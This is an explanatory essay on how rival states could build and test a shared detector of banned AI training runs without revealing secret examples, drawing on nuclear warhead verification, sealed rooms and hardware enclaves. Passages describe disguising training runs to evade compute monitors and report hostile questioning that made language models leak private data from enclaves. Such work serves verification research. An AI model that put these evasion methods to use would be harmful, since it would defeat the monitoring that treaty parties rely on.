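# Training and testing a shared violation detector when the examples are secret

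## Why a shared detector needs examples and what they reveal

A shared detector is a single model or instrument, accepted by rival parties, that reports whether someone has broken a rule they agreed on. Rivals want one because the older method, sending inspectors, reveals so much. Harack argued in *AI Verification* (2026) that human inspectors take in whatever is around them and can recall it later, while engineers can write code that keeps and transmits only what the job requires.

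The proposed detector is increasingly a machine-learning model, which learns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Engineers give it recordings of lawful and unlawful activity, each labeled with the right answer, and adjust it until its answers match the labels. A realistic recording of a prohibited activity usually comes from a party that knows how to carry it out, and a rival may learn from the recording how well that party does it, where, and by what means.

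The question is topical in late 2026. In September, Amodei (2026) called in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for AI developers, including his own company Anthropic, to slow the growth of their models' capabilities. In December, Betz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* that Amodei would support an outright pause only as part of a verifiable global freeze that includes China.

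### The running case: a ban on large training runs

Suppose two states ban AI training runs above a certain size. Training builds a model, and inference uses a finished model to answer queries. The ban does not cover inference. Each state lets the other attach meters to the power supply and network cables of its data centres. A shared detector reads the meters and reports only whether a banned run is under way. The inspected side is the state whose data centre the detector is checking. The supplying side is whichever party provides an example used to build or test the detector.

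Power draw reveals training because the chips in a large run compute together, pause together to exchange results, and then compute again. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports that this makes the power measured at the building's meter rise and fall about once a second. Inference has no such shared rhythm because requests start and finish at irregular times.

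Training and answering queries differ even more in network traffic. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, calculated the traffic from published figures for Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model. A group of 128 chips that trains this model alongside other groups must send and receive about 131 gigabytes a second. The same group answering text queries takes in about 85 kilobytes a second, some 1.5 million times less. By their admittedly rough estimate, newer methods of spreading a training run over distant sites might reduce the training figure to 13.1 megabytes a second, which is still about 150 times the query figure.

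A simple threshold on either signal might be enough if states never cheated. But Scher and Thiergart expect that a state could make training look like inference on many such measures with a modest sacrifice, such as running it 20 percent slower. A useful detector therefore has to recognise both disguised and undisguised training, which is why it needs examples.

### Training data and test data

An example is a stretch of meter readings labelled either "banned training run" or "permitted work". The examples the detector learns from are its training data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, assembled a small-scale version of such a dataset. They ran 867 training jobs, 352 inference jobs and 185 other jobs (such as video rendering) on nine types of Nvidia graphics chip, and logged power, temperature, memory use and six other built-in readings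 once a second. Their detector estimates the probability that a chip is running a training job.

A detector like this can miss a real violation, or it can raise a false alarm by reporting lawful activity as a violation. Rahman and Tajdari measured 1.1 percent misses and 3.06 percent false alarms on ordinary jobs that they had kept out of the training data. The operator can lower the probability threshold for reporting a violation to get fewer misses but more false alarms, or raise it for the opposite effect.

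Treaty violations are presumably rare, so even with error rates this low, most alarms would be false. If 100 jobs out of 100,000 broke the ban, the detector would catch about 99 of them and also flag some 3,060 lawful ones. Each false alarm could lead to a demand for a closer look, which the inspected side hoped to avoid.

Error rates mean little unless they are measured on test data, which are examples the detector was not trained on, because a model can memorise its training data and score perfectly on it. The test data must be new in the same way as the cases the detector will meet in use. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around a single chip's power cables and recorded 930 five-second traces. They put all the traces of any one AI model in either the training data or the test data, so their 97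 percent accuracy is for models that were new to the detector.

The test set can't be tiny either. Even if a detector misses nothing, it must be tested on about 300 independent violations to establish with 95 percent confidence that its true miss rate is below 1 percent. Treaty partners who want a detector they can rely on therefore need two collections of violations, one for training and one that stays unused until the test.

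Public recordings can partly supply both the training and the test examples. Gargiulo and Kulp used seventeen openly available models, so no state had to reveal anything. But their traces came from one chip running models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, whereas a banned run would occupy thousands of chips in a building designed by the inspected side. Kimpson and colleagues had no real readings from such a building, so they simulated them.

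A detector's accuracy also depends on the hardware that produced its training data. Rahman and Tajdari found that a detector trained on one type of data-centre chip was right more than 90 percent of the time on other data-centre chips, while detectors trained on laptop or desktop chips often fell below 50 percent on data-centre chips. Once the training data included runs from the target chip, accuracy on new undisguised runs reached 100 percent. A verifier would therefore want labelled examples from the same machines it will monitor.

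Labelling the readings also requires disclosure, because a rival has no reason to accept the supplying side's word for what was running. Scher and Thiergart suggest giving inspectors temporary access to the code while the meters run, which would yield correctly labelled readings from the right hardware. They also warn that such code contains the model's design and its weights (the numbers learned in training), and that in some futures governments would consider it as secret as the location of their nuclear weapons.

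### What an example gives away

The most obvious secret that examples can reveal is what a side can do. Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025), in *Energon*, ran openly available models on an Nvidia data-centre chip and read its power and temperature seven times a second for two minutes. From such recordings they identified a language model's family 95 percent of the time and recovered details such as the number of layers and attention heads (the parts of a model that relate words to one another) with 100 percent accuracy. As a model runs, the chip's power use climbs in steps, and a model with more layers produces more steps.

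That was inference on one chip, with a short list of candidate models. A meter on a whole building combines the signals of thousands of chips and probably reveals less. It still reveals something, since the tempo of the once-a-second cycle depends, as Kimpson and colleagues note, on the size of the model, the hardware and how the operator divides the work among chips.

An example also reveals details about the site where it was made that have nothing to do with the ban. A long power recording may show when chips overheat, how often equipment fails and how much spare capacity the site has, and network readings may show how its halls connect. These details would interest anyone planning to sabotage the site. Harack lists the fear that a rival will find weaknesses in industrial or military systems among the reasons states withhold information.

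A state could also disguise a violation, and Gargiulo and Kulp tested four ways of doing so. In the hardest case, the operator updates only a small part of the model and mixes the updates in with ordinary queries. A detector trained only on undisguised work caught 30 to 74 percent of these runs. It caught 48 to 88 percent after training on the other three disguises, and 86 to 100 percent after training on this disguise applied to other models. A separate rule that looked for a characteristic dip in power closed most of the gap, but the researchers had to know the disguise to write the rule. The most valuable example a state could contribute is therefore a recording of its own best disguise. Sharing it spoils the disguise and also teaches the rival a method that might work against other monitors.

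Some examples are dangerous no matter who sees them. Harack gives the case of a test of what an AI model knows about biological weapons. Whoever writes the test may need that knowledge, and whoever reads it may acquire some. The two rivals could share an interest in keeping such material from terrorists or a third state. In the running case, the equivalent is the code for a large and efficient training run. A smaller country might learn a great deal from it, even if the other great power would learn little.

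### The problem of confession

A state that supplies a real example of a violation may be supplying evidence against itself. It can safely admit to recordings made before the ban took effect, but these show old chips and methods and become less useful over time. A recording made afterwards proves that the state broke the ban, unless the treaty exempts the recording. If both states have complied, no new example exists until one of them does what the detector is meant to catch.

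This skews the supply of examples, because an honest state has few to offer and a cheating state has strong reasons to withhold or doctor its many. Sharing even lawful old recordings carries a risk. If a state hands over recordings of ten large runs, its rival may ask whether there were others and compare the ten with what the state declared at the time. The difficulty is worse under other treaties, since a genuine example of a breach of a biological weapons ban, for instance, would be a weapons programme.

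### Field Test 34: the dilemma measured

The United States once measured the trade-off between secrecy and certainty. In the 1960s it proposed that it and the Soviet Union each destroy nuclear weapons under observation and transfer the uranium to peaceful uses. Before admitting foreign observers, the Defense Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency wanted to know what an observer would learn. The Federation of American Scientists' *Project CLOUD GAP* documents the joint programme they had set up in 1963 to study such questions. In 1967 the programme ran Field Test 34 at four plants that handled retired weapons. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Demonstrated Destruction of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a formerly secret report, gives the results.

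The detector in this test was a team of two or four inspectors. They examined 40 real weapons and 32 fakes, in four identical batches. They had to call each one real unless they could give a reason for calling it fake. The fakes ranged from a practice bomb with a small ball of plutonium inside to a converted missile warhead that the organisers expected to pass every check. Different teams worked at four levels of access. Specialists from the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons plants, watched everything and listed each classified fact that was exposed, whether or not the inspectors noticed it.

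| Access to the weapons | Classified items revealed in the whole exercise | Real weapons called real | Fakes called fake | Value of the information to a foreign state (experts' average score) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside only: measuring and weighing, markings taped over | 34 | 85% | 3% | 8.6 |
| Plus a look through access doors, and Geiger counters | 41 | 90% | 40% | 18.1 |
| Plus photographs, neutron counters and gamma spectrometers | 60 | 92% | 53% | 27.4 |
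| Plus X-ray plates | 112 | 95% | 62% | 97.2 |

Overall, correct calls rose from 49 percent at the lowest level to 81 percent at the highest. A team that called every object real without looking would have scored 56 percent, better than the teams at the lowest level, because 40 of the 72 objects were real. If accepting a fake as real counts as missing a violation, inspectors who saw only the outside missed 97 percent of the violations and raised false alarms on 15 percent of the genuine weapons. With X-rays they still missed 38 percent, though one of the four types of fake was meant to fool X-rays too.

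The count of 112 items includes repeats, since inspectors could learn the same fact at more than one plant. There were 33 distinct secrets at the lowest level and 60 at the highest. Many came from objects that nobody had thought of as secret. Inspectors worked out the dimensions of weapon cores from empty shipping containers. The length of an antenna on a casing showed the frequency of a weapon's radar. One team picked up a speck of radioactive material, and analyzing it revealed another classified fact.

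After the test, a panel of weapons experts scored what each level of access would be worth to the Soviet Union and to a country without nuclear weapons, such as Sweden. They judged that the X-ray plates would add more for the Soviets, and that the radiation readings, which identify the materials, would add more for the country without weapons. They also scored a fifth level, full access to the dismantling, which was not tried in the field. Its average score was 445.2, though a few very high scores raised that average. In a desk exercise, teams from the weapons laboratories classified every object correctly only at this level. The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded that only unrestricted access to every step of the dismantling could make inspectors reasonably sure that the weapons were real. Raising accuracy from about 80 percent to 100 percent therefore meant raising the experts'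 score from 97.2 to 445.2.

The agency thought a purpose-built plant with masked casings and all-purpose tools would help by cutting the number of items revealed at the lowest level from 34 to one. But confidence at that level would remain very low, and the plant would still reveal 59 items at the X-ray level.

Staff at the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, in *Project Cloud Gap* (1967), were blunter and saw no way to be sure the devices were real weapons without firing them. They had doubted the value of the test from the start, partly because officials had already decided that it would not matter whether the destroyed weapons were real, provided the agreed amounts of uranium and plutonium were transferred. That decision sensibly narrows the problem, but it makes verification depend entirely on measuring the material, which was the task the inspectors performed worst.

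The measurements took place in the host's laboratories. Inspectors took part in 504 sample operations. The hosts falsified 187 of these, and the inspectors correctly identified seven. Technicians swapped a chemical for one of a different strength while the inspectors watched, and adjusted an instrument by remote control to overstate the share of uranium-235, the isotope that matters for weapons. Most of the seven detections followed a breakdown or a slip, such as a technician remarking in front of the inspectors that someone had changed a part overnight. A final team of three professional laboratory scientists faced 12 falsified operations and detected none. A rival who supplies labelled examples from its own instruments would have similar opportunities to omit or falsify them.

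All of the inspectors were American. The 26 men in the main exercise were serving or retired military officers, and their ten days of preparation included a refresher on the design of American nuclear weapons. A Soviet team would have lacked this training data, so a rival would probably have done worse than their 49 to 81 percent. But the exercise may understate how much would leak, because the inspectors recorded only 56 percent of the classified facts in front of them, and Soviet weapon designers might well have recorded more.

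### Four proposed ways out

Real examples can stay inside a sealed facility, a room or computer from which only a pre-agreed output can leave. An information barrier similarly measures a secret object and shows the inspector only a yes or a no. Training can instead use substitutes that are simulated, produced by a generative model, or recorded from prohibited-type activity staged openly for the purpose. The rivals can also train one model together while each keeps its own recordings at home and sends out only changes to the model. Or the detector can learn only what permitted work looks like and raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar, which requires no examples of violations. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) tried this last approach on a single chip.

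## Using real examples inside a sealed facility

A substitute for a real example contains only what its maker knows about cheating. A state that breaks a ban will use its own methods on its own machines, and its rival may never have thought of those methods. Gargiulo and Kulp's detector, for instance, caught far more of the best-disguised runs once it had trained on that disguise. This is the argument for giving the detector the real recordings inside a sealed facility.

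If the seal holds, the supplying side can contribute examples it would never hand over, such as a recording of its best disguise or material that would be dangerous in anyone's hands. This method therefore depends on the seal. People who work on nuclear warheads have the longest experience of trying to build one.

### Attributes, templates and information barriers

A treaty that requires states to destroy warheads needs a way to confirm that an object presented for destruction is a warhead and not a dummy. Brubaker (2019), of the American weapons laboratory Sandia, divides the methods into two classes. Attribute methods accept any object that has certain agreed, measurable properties. Template methods measure an object already known to be a warhead, store the result and accept other objects whose measurements match it.

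Typical attributes are the total mass of plutonium and the ratio of two of its isotopes, according to *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). An attribute test needs no example, but a host could presumably pass it with a plain lump of plutonium that has the right mass and isotope ratio. A template should be harder to fool because an item can be compared with it on much more than a few properties.

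A template is also the closest thing in nuclear arms control to a real training example, and it has the same problem of secrecy. Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, told a U.S.-China workshop that the template is itself likely to be classified, so someone must keep it secure and make the comparison out of the inspector's sight. Separately, the template is worthless if the reference object was a fake.

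A template can hold very little data. Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System compares an item with its template using just 16 numbers, as Glaser, Barak and colleagues (2020) describe in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification*. Staff at Pantex, an American weapons plant, have used an earlier version since 1994 to confirm the identity of plutonium cores in closed containers.

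Both methods usually rely on an information barrier to keep the full measurement from the inspector. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that this moves the problem from verifying the warhead to verifying the barrier. The inspector needs to know that the barrier does not accept fake warheads, and the host needs to know that it does not store or transmit the measurement. Neither can check by looking inside, because a modern chip has millions of parts about 50 nanometres across, too small for X-ray imaging to resolve.

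Kowitt and colleagues built a barrier with no software and no programmable chips. Its roughly 500 parts, such as resistors and transistors, are each about a centimetre in size, and either side can X-ray them or take them apart. Only 15 carry the raw signal. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and the device counts the neutrons that arrive in two short time windows. One window covers an energy that uranium-235, the weapons isotope, absorbs strongly, and the other covers energies that it does not. The ratio of the two counts falls as the amount of uranium-235 rises. A row of lights shows the counts. A uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam prevents the inspector from calculating the amount in the object.

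In the trial, highly enriched uranium stood in for a warhead and gave a ratio of 0.372. Depleted uranium stood in for a fake and gave 0.482. The difference was six times the measurement error. To guard against a doctored device, the inspector can supply several copies of the device and let the host take apart all but two. With ten copies, a malicious substitution would go undetected at most one time in 45.

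The test objects were flat plates, and the team has not yet tried plutonium or a fake with the right material in the wrong shape. The bigger limitation for a shared AI detector is that a circuit this simple can do little more than count. Recognising a disguised training run takes the kind of chip that Kowitt and colleagues deliberately avoided. They also note that no state has yet tried to verify the dismantling of warheads under an agreement with another, so there is no diplomatic precedent to follow.

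### A measurement that never contains the secret

*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) proposed a way to compare warheads without any instrument recording the secret, so no barrier is needed to hide it. A zero-knowledge protocol convinces someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

Physics World's *Nuclear-inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* (2014) explains the idea with cups and buckets. A host has two cups of 37 marbles each and wants to prove that they hold the same number without revealing it. Out of sight, the host puts 63 marbles into each of two buckets. The inspector chooses which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts the marbles in each bucket. Both hold 100, the total the two sides had agreed on, so the inspector learns nothing about how many marbles each cup held.

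Suppose one cup is a fake with only 30 marbles. The host can put 63 marbles in one bucket and 70 in the other, and hope that the inspector pairs the fake with the bucket of 70, so that both totals are 100. If the inspector pairs them the other way, the totals are 107 and 93. The host has a one in two chance of going undetected in each round, and a one in 32 chance over five rounds. The wrong totals also show that the cups differ by seven marbles, so a host who cheats risks revealing its own secret.

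In the real protocol, neutrons pass through the warhead and leave bubbles in a row of detectors. The host loads the detectors beforehand with the "negative" of a genuine warhead, which is enough bubbles to bring each detector to the same agreed total. The inspector chooses which set of detectors goes with which object. If both objects are genuine, the detectors give the flat reading that an empty beam would have produced.

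Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, tried this with two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium hidden under a hood. They used seven detectors and an agreed total of about 1,200 bubbles. When the hidden pattern matched the reference, the counts scattered randomly around the total. The method clearly detected a pattern swapped from left to right, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. The evidence was weaker when an aluminium cube replaced a steel one, a difference that chance alone would produce about once in 77 tries. More bubbles or repeated tests should help, but measuring metal cubes at one angle and one neutron energy is much simpler than inspecting a warhead.

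The warhead protocol probably can't be used to seal the detector's training data, although it would be ideal if it could. It in effect subtracts one object from another, so the result is blank only if the two are meant to be identical, as warheads of the same type are. Large training runs are not meant to be identical, so subtracting one power recording from another would leave a remainder full of information. A detector of training runs also has to generalise from many unlike examples, which requires a computer to process the recordings themselves.

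### A sealed room for AI records

In 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, published Cankaya's working draft *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. The draft describes where such a computer might be placed. It assumes the worst case, in which two hostile governments each work closely with their own companies.

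The design depends on hashes, which are short strings of characters computed from files. Anyone who has a file can recompute its hash, and any change to the file produces a different hash, but nobody can work back from the hash to the file. A state can therefore commit itself to a record without showing it by handing over the record's hash. Each side may suspect a hidden weakness in the other's hash formula. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), a protocol for tracking warheads, therefore combines formulas so that neither side has to rely on the other's.

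Cankaya's procedure runs as follows:

1. Taps on the cables that connect a group of AI servers to the outside world copy all the traffic and compute hashes of it. The inspecting state receives only the hashes. The inspected state keeps the traffic and a list of what each stretch of it was.
2. A glass splitter sends a copy of each tap's output to the inspected state, which recomputes the hashes to make sure that the tap has sent nothing else.
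3. At any later time, the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random and sends its choice through a one-way link.
4. The inspected state must enter the matching records into an air-gapped room, meaning one with no connection to any outside network except the controlled links. The room stands inside its own data centre. If a record is missing or does not match its hash, the state has failed the check.
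5. At least three computers in the room, one trusted by each state and one by a third party, separately rerun the computation that the records describe. They then apply the agreed rules, such as whether the work was training or inference.
6. If the computers agree, the result leaves the room. By default it contains only the hashes checked, or, after a violation, the hashes of the suspicious records. If they disagree, nothing leaves and the states investigate.

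The inspected state's own equipment re-sends every outgoing message with new timing, in case someone has hidden a signal in the pulses of light. The inspecting state gets a copy of what went out, so it can check that nobody altered the message on the way.

Random sampling keeps the work manageable because the number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many records there are. As with test data, if 300 randomly chosen records show no violations, we can say with 95 percent confidence that fewer than 1 percent of all records break the rules. With 3,000 records, that limit falls to 0.1 percent. Sampling works less well against rare violations, since 300 checks have only a 26 percent chance of catching something that affects one record in a thousand. A banned training run should leave many records, which makes it a good target for sampling. But the taps in step 1 suit inference better than training.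 To monitor training, Cankaya says, the states would have to treat a whole cluster as one unit or tap the much faster cables between the chips.

### Training the detector in the same room

Cankaya designed the room for evaluating evidence and does not propose training a shared detector there, so any account of the changes needed for training is inference.

Both states would now bring data, after first exchanging hashes of their recordings so that neither could swap files later. In the running case, they would bring labelled meter readings and enough of the underlying records to check the labels. The computers could rerun parts of the recorded work to confirm that a run labelled as training really was training. This would be a big improvement on Scher and Thiergart's suggestion, which required showing the code to human inspectors. However, nobody could tell from these checks whether a state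 had brought examples of its best disguise.

The room might also ease the problem that supplying an example can amount to confessing a violation. If the agreed program never reports who supplied which example, a state could contribute a recording made after the ban began without any foreigner seeing it. A government would have to be confident to try this, because the rival's computer would hold the recording throughout the training.

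Choosing a site for the room is harder for training than for evaluation. An evaluation exposes only the inspected side's secrets, so the room can be in that side's data centre, under its guards. In training, each side's computer would process the other's recordings in readable form, and neither state would want the other to be the sole host. They could choose a site in a third country and guard it together, but they would lose one of the main protections in Cankaya's design, that confidential data never leave the monitored building, even in encrypted form. Each state would also want to re-send outgoing messages through its own equipment, since a leak could now expose either state's secrets.

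Engineers normally improve a detector by looking at the cases it gets wrong, but here nobody may look at the secret examples. The engineers would probably have to perfect the code outside the facility on public recordings, run it inside on the secret ones, and receive only a few agreed figures, such as the rate of misses. Every figure reveals something about the secret recordings, and so does every repeat of the training with a slightly different set of examples. The states would need to limit both the figures released and the repeats.

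The three computers must also produce the same detector, down to the last digit, or comparing them proves nothing. This is difficult because AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Cankaya proposes recording the chip type, the software versions, how the operator divided the work among chips and the number of items processed together, so that another machine can rerun the computation in the same order.

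Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a state that controlled these could steer the result. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a coin-flip procedure for its network tap that would also work here. Each side commits to a number, then both reveal their numbers, and the combination supplies the randomness. This exactness slows training, but the slowdown should be tolerable because a detector that reads power and network meters can be far smaller than the models it is meant to detect.

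Afterwards the states would have to wipe the recordings, the half-trained versions of the detector and the logs. Cankaya suggests filling a machine's memory with random data that it cannot compress, then asking for randomly chosen pieces back. A machine that returns them all promptly has no room left for anything else. For a group of servers, this takes tens of minutes for working memory and hours for solid-state drives. The draft leaves open whether the drives have spare capacity that the method cannot reach. Since the room may hold only three racks of equipment, the states could crush the drives instead. Each state would still have its original examples at home and could bring them back to retrain the detector, and the hashes would show whether they were the same files.

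The greatest change is in how much information can leave the facility. Pass-or-fail verdicts on 1,000 records contain at most 1,000 bits. A small detector with a million adjustable numbers of 16 bits each contains 16 million bits, and all of those numbers may depend on the secret examples. The computers can confirm that the detector is exactly what the agreed program produces from the committed data, but not that nobody will be able to extract secrets from it, so secrets could still leave the facility inside the detector.

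The states could avoid this by keeping every copy of the detector in a sealed room, bringing new readings there and releasing only the verdicts. The output would then be as narrow as in Cankaya's design. But the states would need a guarded room at or near every monitored site for as long as the treaty lasts, whereas a detector that both sides were free to copy could run anywhere.

### Hardware enclaves

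A hardware enclave is a much cheaper kind of seal. It is a protected part of a processor whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. On request, the chip signs a statement, called an attestation, containing a hash of the code running in the enclave. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's key and compare the hash with that of the agreed code.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, ran language models inside enclaves on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100 chip. In their "trusted model environment", several parties submit private documents, a model inside the enclave answers questions about them, and the parties receive only the answers. They did not test it on treaty verification, but a shared detector could conceivably work this way. A general-purpose model would read a state's real examples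 alongside the new meter readings and report whether the readings indicate a violation. No one would need to train a separate model or take it out of the enclave.

Experiments by Duddu and He show that sealing the chip is not enough if the model can reveal secrets in its answers. When they put hostile questions to unprotected models, 49 to 100 percent of the answers disclosed private details, although nobody had broken into the enclave. They then trained the models to resist such questions and added a second model that checks each answer for private details and has it rewritten if it reveals any. Disclosure fell to 5 percent or less in every test.

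That rate is still high if a rival can ask many times, and the true rate may be higher because Duddu and He counted only names, places, dates and similar details that an automatic tool had marked in advance. The tool would not have marked the number of layers in a state's AI model. A detector that can answer only "yes" or "no" would leak far less with each question.

Enclaves are attractive mainly because they are fast. Duddu and He cite benchmarks in which running a model inside an enclave reduces performance by less than 7 percent. Cryptographic methods can protect the data without a trusted chip, but one method they cite takes about five minutes to produce each token, or fragment of a word, with a fairly small language model.

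To get this speed, Duddu and He's design assumes that every party trusts the chip's manufacturer, which rivals are unlikely to do. The design also does not deal with attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour, such as its power use. Intel and Nvidia are both American, so under a treaty between the United States and China, China would be relying on a signature that the American government might be able to forge with a company's help. Cankaya thinks it unlikely that rivals would trust commercial suppliers to resist foreign governments, let alone the suppliers' own government.

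### When neither side trusts the other's chips

A saboteur at the factory can also corrupt the sealed room's chips almost invisibly. Cankaya mentions an attack that alters only the chemical treatment of the silicon, leaving the circuitry and layout unchanged, and an electron microscope would probably not reveal it. Nuclear arms controllers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, but according to Cankaya they have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

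In Cankaya's design, the two sides don't need a chip they both trust. Each state puts its own computer in the room, and a result leaves only if all the computers agree. To hide a violation, the inspected state would have to make its rival's computer report a clean result. If the rival tries to send a secret out inside the verdict, the inspected state's computer will produce a different verdict, which blocks the release. The only parts both sides have to trust are glass splitters, one-way optical links and enclosures, which contain no logic and which either side can take away and examine.

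In the sealed room, the inspecting side's own machine does the analysis. This deals with the weakness that Field Test 34 exposed, where the hosts ran the laboratory instruments and could falsify results almost unnoticed.

Rerunning a large AI workload takes fast chips, which are so complex that even their owner cannot be sure they are trustworthy. Cankaya therefore splits the job between two machines. A fast chip receives the inputs and computes the answer, while a small, simple computer holds the inspected state's claimed answer and compares the two. The fast chip never receives the claimed answer, so a doctored chip cannot simply copy it. This safeguard would not work for training a new detector, because nobody has a claimed answer in advance. Each state could only compare its detector with the ones the other computers produced.

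Using redundant computers protects against false results much better than it protects secrets. All the computers must agree, so one sound computer is enough to stop a false result. But each computer holds the secrets, so a doctored one could leak them by itself, for example through a faint radio signal or a disturbance on the power line. Adding computers doesn't prevent such leaks and may make them more likely. The states have to rely on shielding, filters and guards instead.

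Cankaya accepts that a monitored data centre can tolerate a small leak, but argues that even a few bits leaking from the evaluation room could matter. The draft does not settle how to supply the room with power safely. If the states used the room for training, both would be exposed.

The computers also have to fail in different ways, or a single flaw could defeat all of them, so Cankaya wants them built from independently sourced parts with little code in common. Any state can create a deadlock by making its own computer give a wrong answer. In a training session, this would give a veto to any state that disliked the detector's test results. A deliberate fault can also pass one bit of information to the outside, so the draft calls for an agreed limit on faults.

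Most of this has been proposed but not built. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a demonstration version of their network tap would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) include small computer clusters that both sides can physically secure in their list of what still has to be built. They expect states could get around monitoring devices of this kind until the research has made substantial progress. Cankaya warns that an attacker could meanwhile practise in secret on a replica of the system and use only the methods that had worked reliably. The attacker would still have to beat every layer of protection at once.

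## Using simulated, staged or machine-written examples

Made-up violations need not contain anyone's secrets, so rivals who trained their detector on them could publish the whole collection and would not need a sealed room. They could produce as many examples as they wanted without confessing to anything. The labels would also be reliable, because whoever makes an example decides what it shows.

Artificial examples work only if their makers know enough about violations to imitate them. The makers can stage the prohibited activity and record it, calculate what an instrument would read when pointed at a given object, or have a generative model, such as a chatbot or an image generator, produce new text or pictures that resemble the ones it learned from.

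### Staging the prohibited activity

Staged examples are the most realistic substitutes because both the activity and the instrument are real. Rahman and Tajdari staged their 867 training jobs, running them in order to record them. Two states could do the same on a larger scale by exempting a few big runs from their ban. They might train a model with a published design on meaningless text, which should produce much the same power and network readings without giving anyone a powerful new model.

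Each big run would use thousands of chips, though perhaps not for long. The rhythm in the power supply repeats about once a second, so a few minutes of recording might be enough. But the detector needs examples of many model designs, machines and disguises, and repeated recordings of one run are not independent examples. A state that planned to cheat could still leave its best disguise out of the examples.

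Violations of some treaties cannot be staged. Partners to a ban on nuclear explosions, for example, cannot set one off to train a detector, so they would have to calculate what the instruments would have recorded.

### Simulating nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has not entered into force, bans all nuclear explosions. Most nuclear powers take this to allow experiments that compress plutonium with conventional explosives, as long as no self-sustaining chain reaction starts. The United States has accused Russia and China of setting off such reactions in tests too small for the treaty's monitoring stations to detect. To catch such tests, de Troullioud de Lanversin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning inference of fission yields from gamma spectroscopy*, trained a detector entirely on simulated readings.

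An inspector would visit the test chamber between a month and a year after the experiment and measure the gamma rays coming through the wall of the steel vessel that contained it. A larger explosion leaves more radioactive fission products, which emit gamma rays at known energies. But the reading also depends on facts the inspector may not know, such as how much plutonium the host used, how thick the vessel is and when the experiment took place.

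The team dealt with these unknowns by simulating every combination of 1,000 explosive yields, 11 delays, six vessel thicknesses, ten masses of plutonium, two initial shapes and five measuring times, which gave 6.6 million readings. They made ten copies of each reading with different random noise, making 66 million in total. From each reading they calculated 82 ratios, each comparing the gamma rays from a fission product with those from plutonium. A machine-learning program built from many small decision trees learned to tell from these ratios whether the yield was above a chosen limit.

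The detector was right more than 95 percent of the time for explosions only 100 grams above or below a limit equivalent to one kilogram of TNT. With a limit of ten kilograms, it missed 2 percent of 13-kilogram explosions and raised false alarms on 13 percent of nine-kilogram ones. Another version estimated the yield itself, with an average error of 12.4 percent. But the host may consider the yield secret, and the version that reports only "above" or "below" reveals less.

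De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues built this detector without needing anyone's secrets, using open-source software and published nuclear data. They posted 13.2 million of the simulated readings online, so a suspicious government could check or repeat the work. The host doesn't need to reveal the true mass of plutonium or thickness of the vessel, provided both lie within the simulated ranges. The team recommends making those ranges wide, because the detector did poorly on cases outside them.

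The test data came from the same simulator as the training data, so if the simulator gets some of the physics wrong, the detector will learn the error and score higher on the test because of it. The simulated debris, for example, coats the inside of the vessel evenly. The team tried other arrangements and found little difference, but they have no measurements from a real test to compare with and don't expect any soon.

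The accepted rule also forbids something the detector does not measure directly, a self-sustaining chain reaction. Earlier work by the same team found that only such a reaction can produce a yield above a few tens of grams. A high gamma-ray reading would therefore prove a violation, but a low one would not prove compliance. De Troullioud de Lanversin and colleagues suggest that states might do better to agree on a yield limit, which inspectors could verify. They are fairly confident that a limit of about one gram would stop a newcomer from using such tests to design warheads, but they don't know how much it would restrain the established nuclear powers.

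### The Chinese warhead scheme

Warheads are harder to simulate in the open because their design is the main secret. In *Verification Technical Scheme for Deep Learning Algorithm* (2025), Lyu, Lyu and colleagues at the China Institute of Atomic Energy, a state nuclear laboratory, nevertheless proposed training a neural network on simulated warheads. They wanted the network to learn what different warheads have in common, so that it would not need a template, which may come from a fake warhead, may leak secrets and fits only one design.

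First, a source fires low-energy neutrons at the object. These neutrons readily split atoms of uranium-235, but rarely those of the more common uranium-238. The splitting atoms release faster neutrons, which pass through a polyethylene plate with a 20-by-20 grid of holes. The host has filled 60 percent of the holes with polyethylene rods, in a random pattern that the inspector doesn't know. Behind the plate, 1,024 small detectors record the fast neutrons as bubbles. The detectors contain no electronics in which someone could hide a back door.

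In the simulations, the readings without the plate plainly showed a ball-shaped object. With the plate in place, the outline disappeared, and different patterns of rods gave different readings for the same warhead. But because every pattern fills the same share of the holes, an object with less uranium-235 still produced visibly lower neutron counts whatever the pattern. Lyu and colleagues labelled each simulated reading according to whether the object contained enough uranium, sufficiently enriched, for a chain reaction. Their fakes had lower enrichment, missing uranium, or lead in place of uranium.

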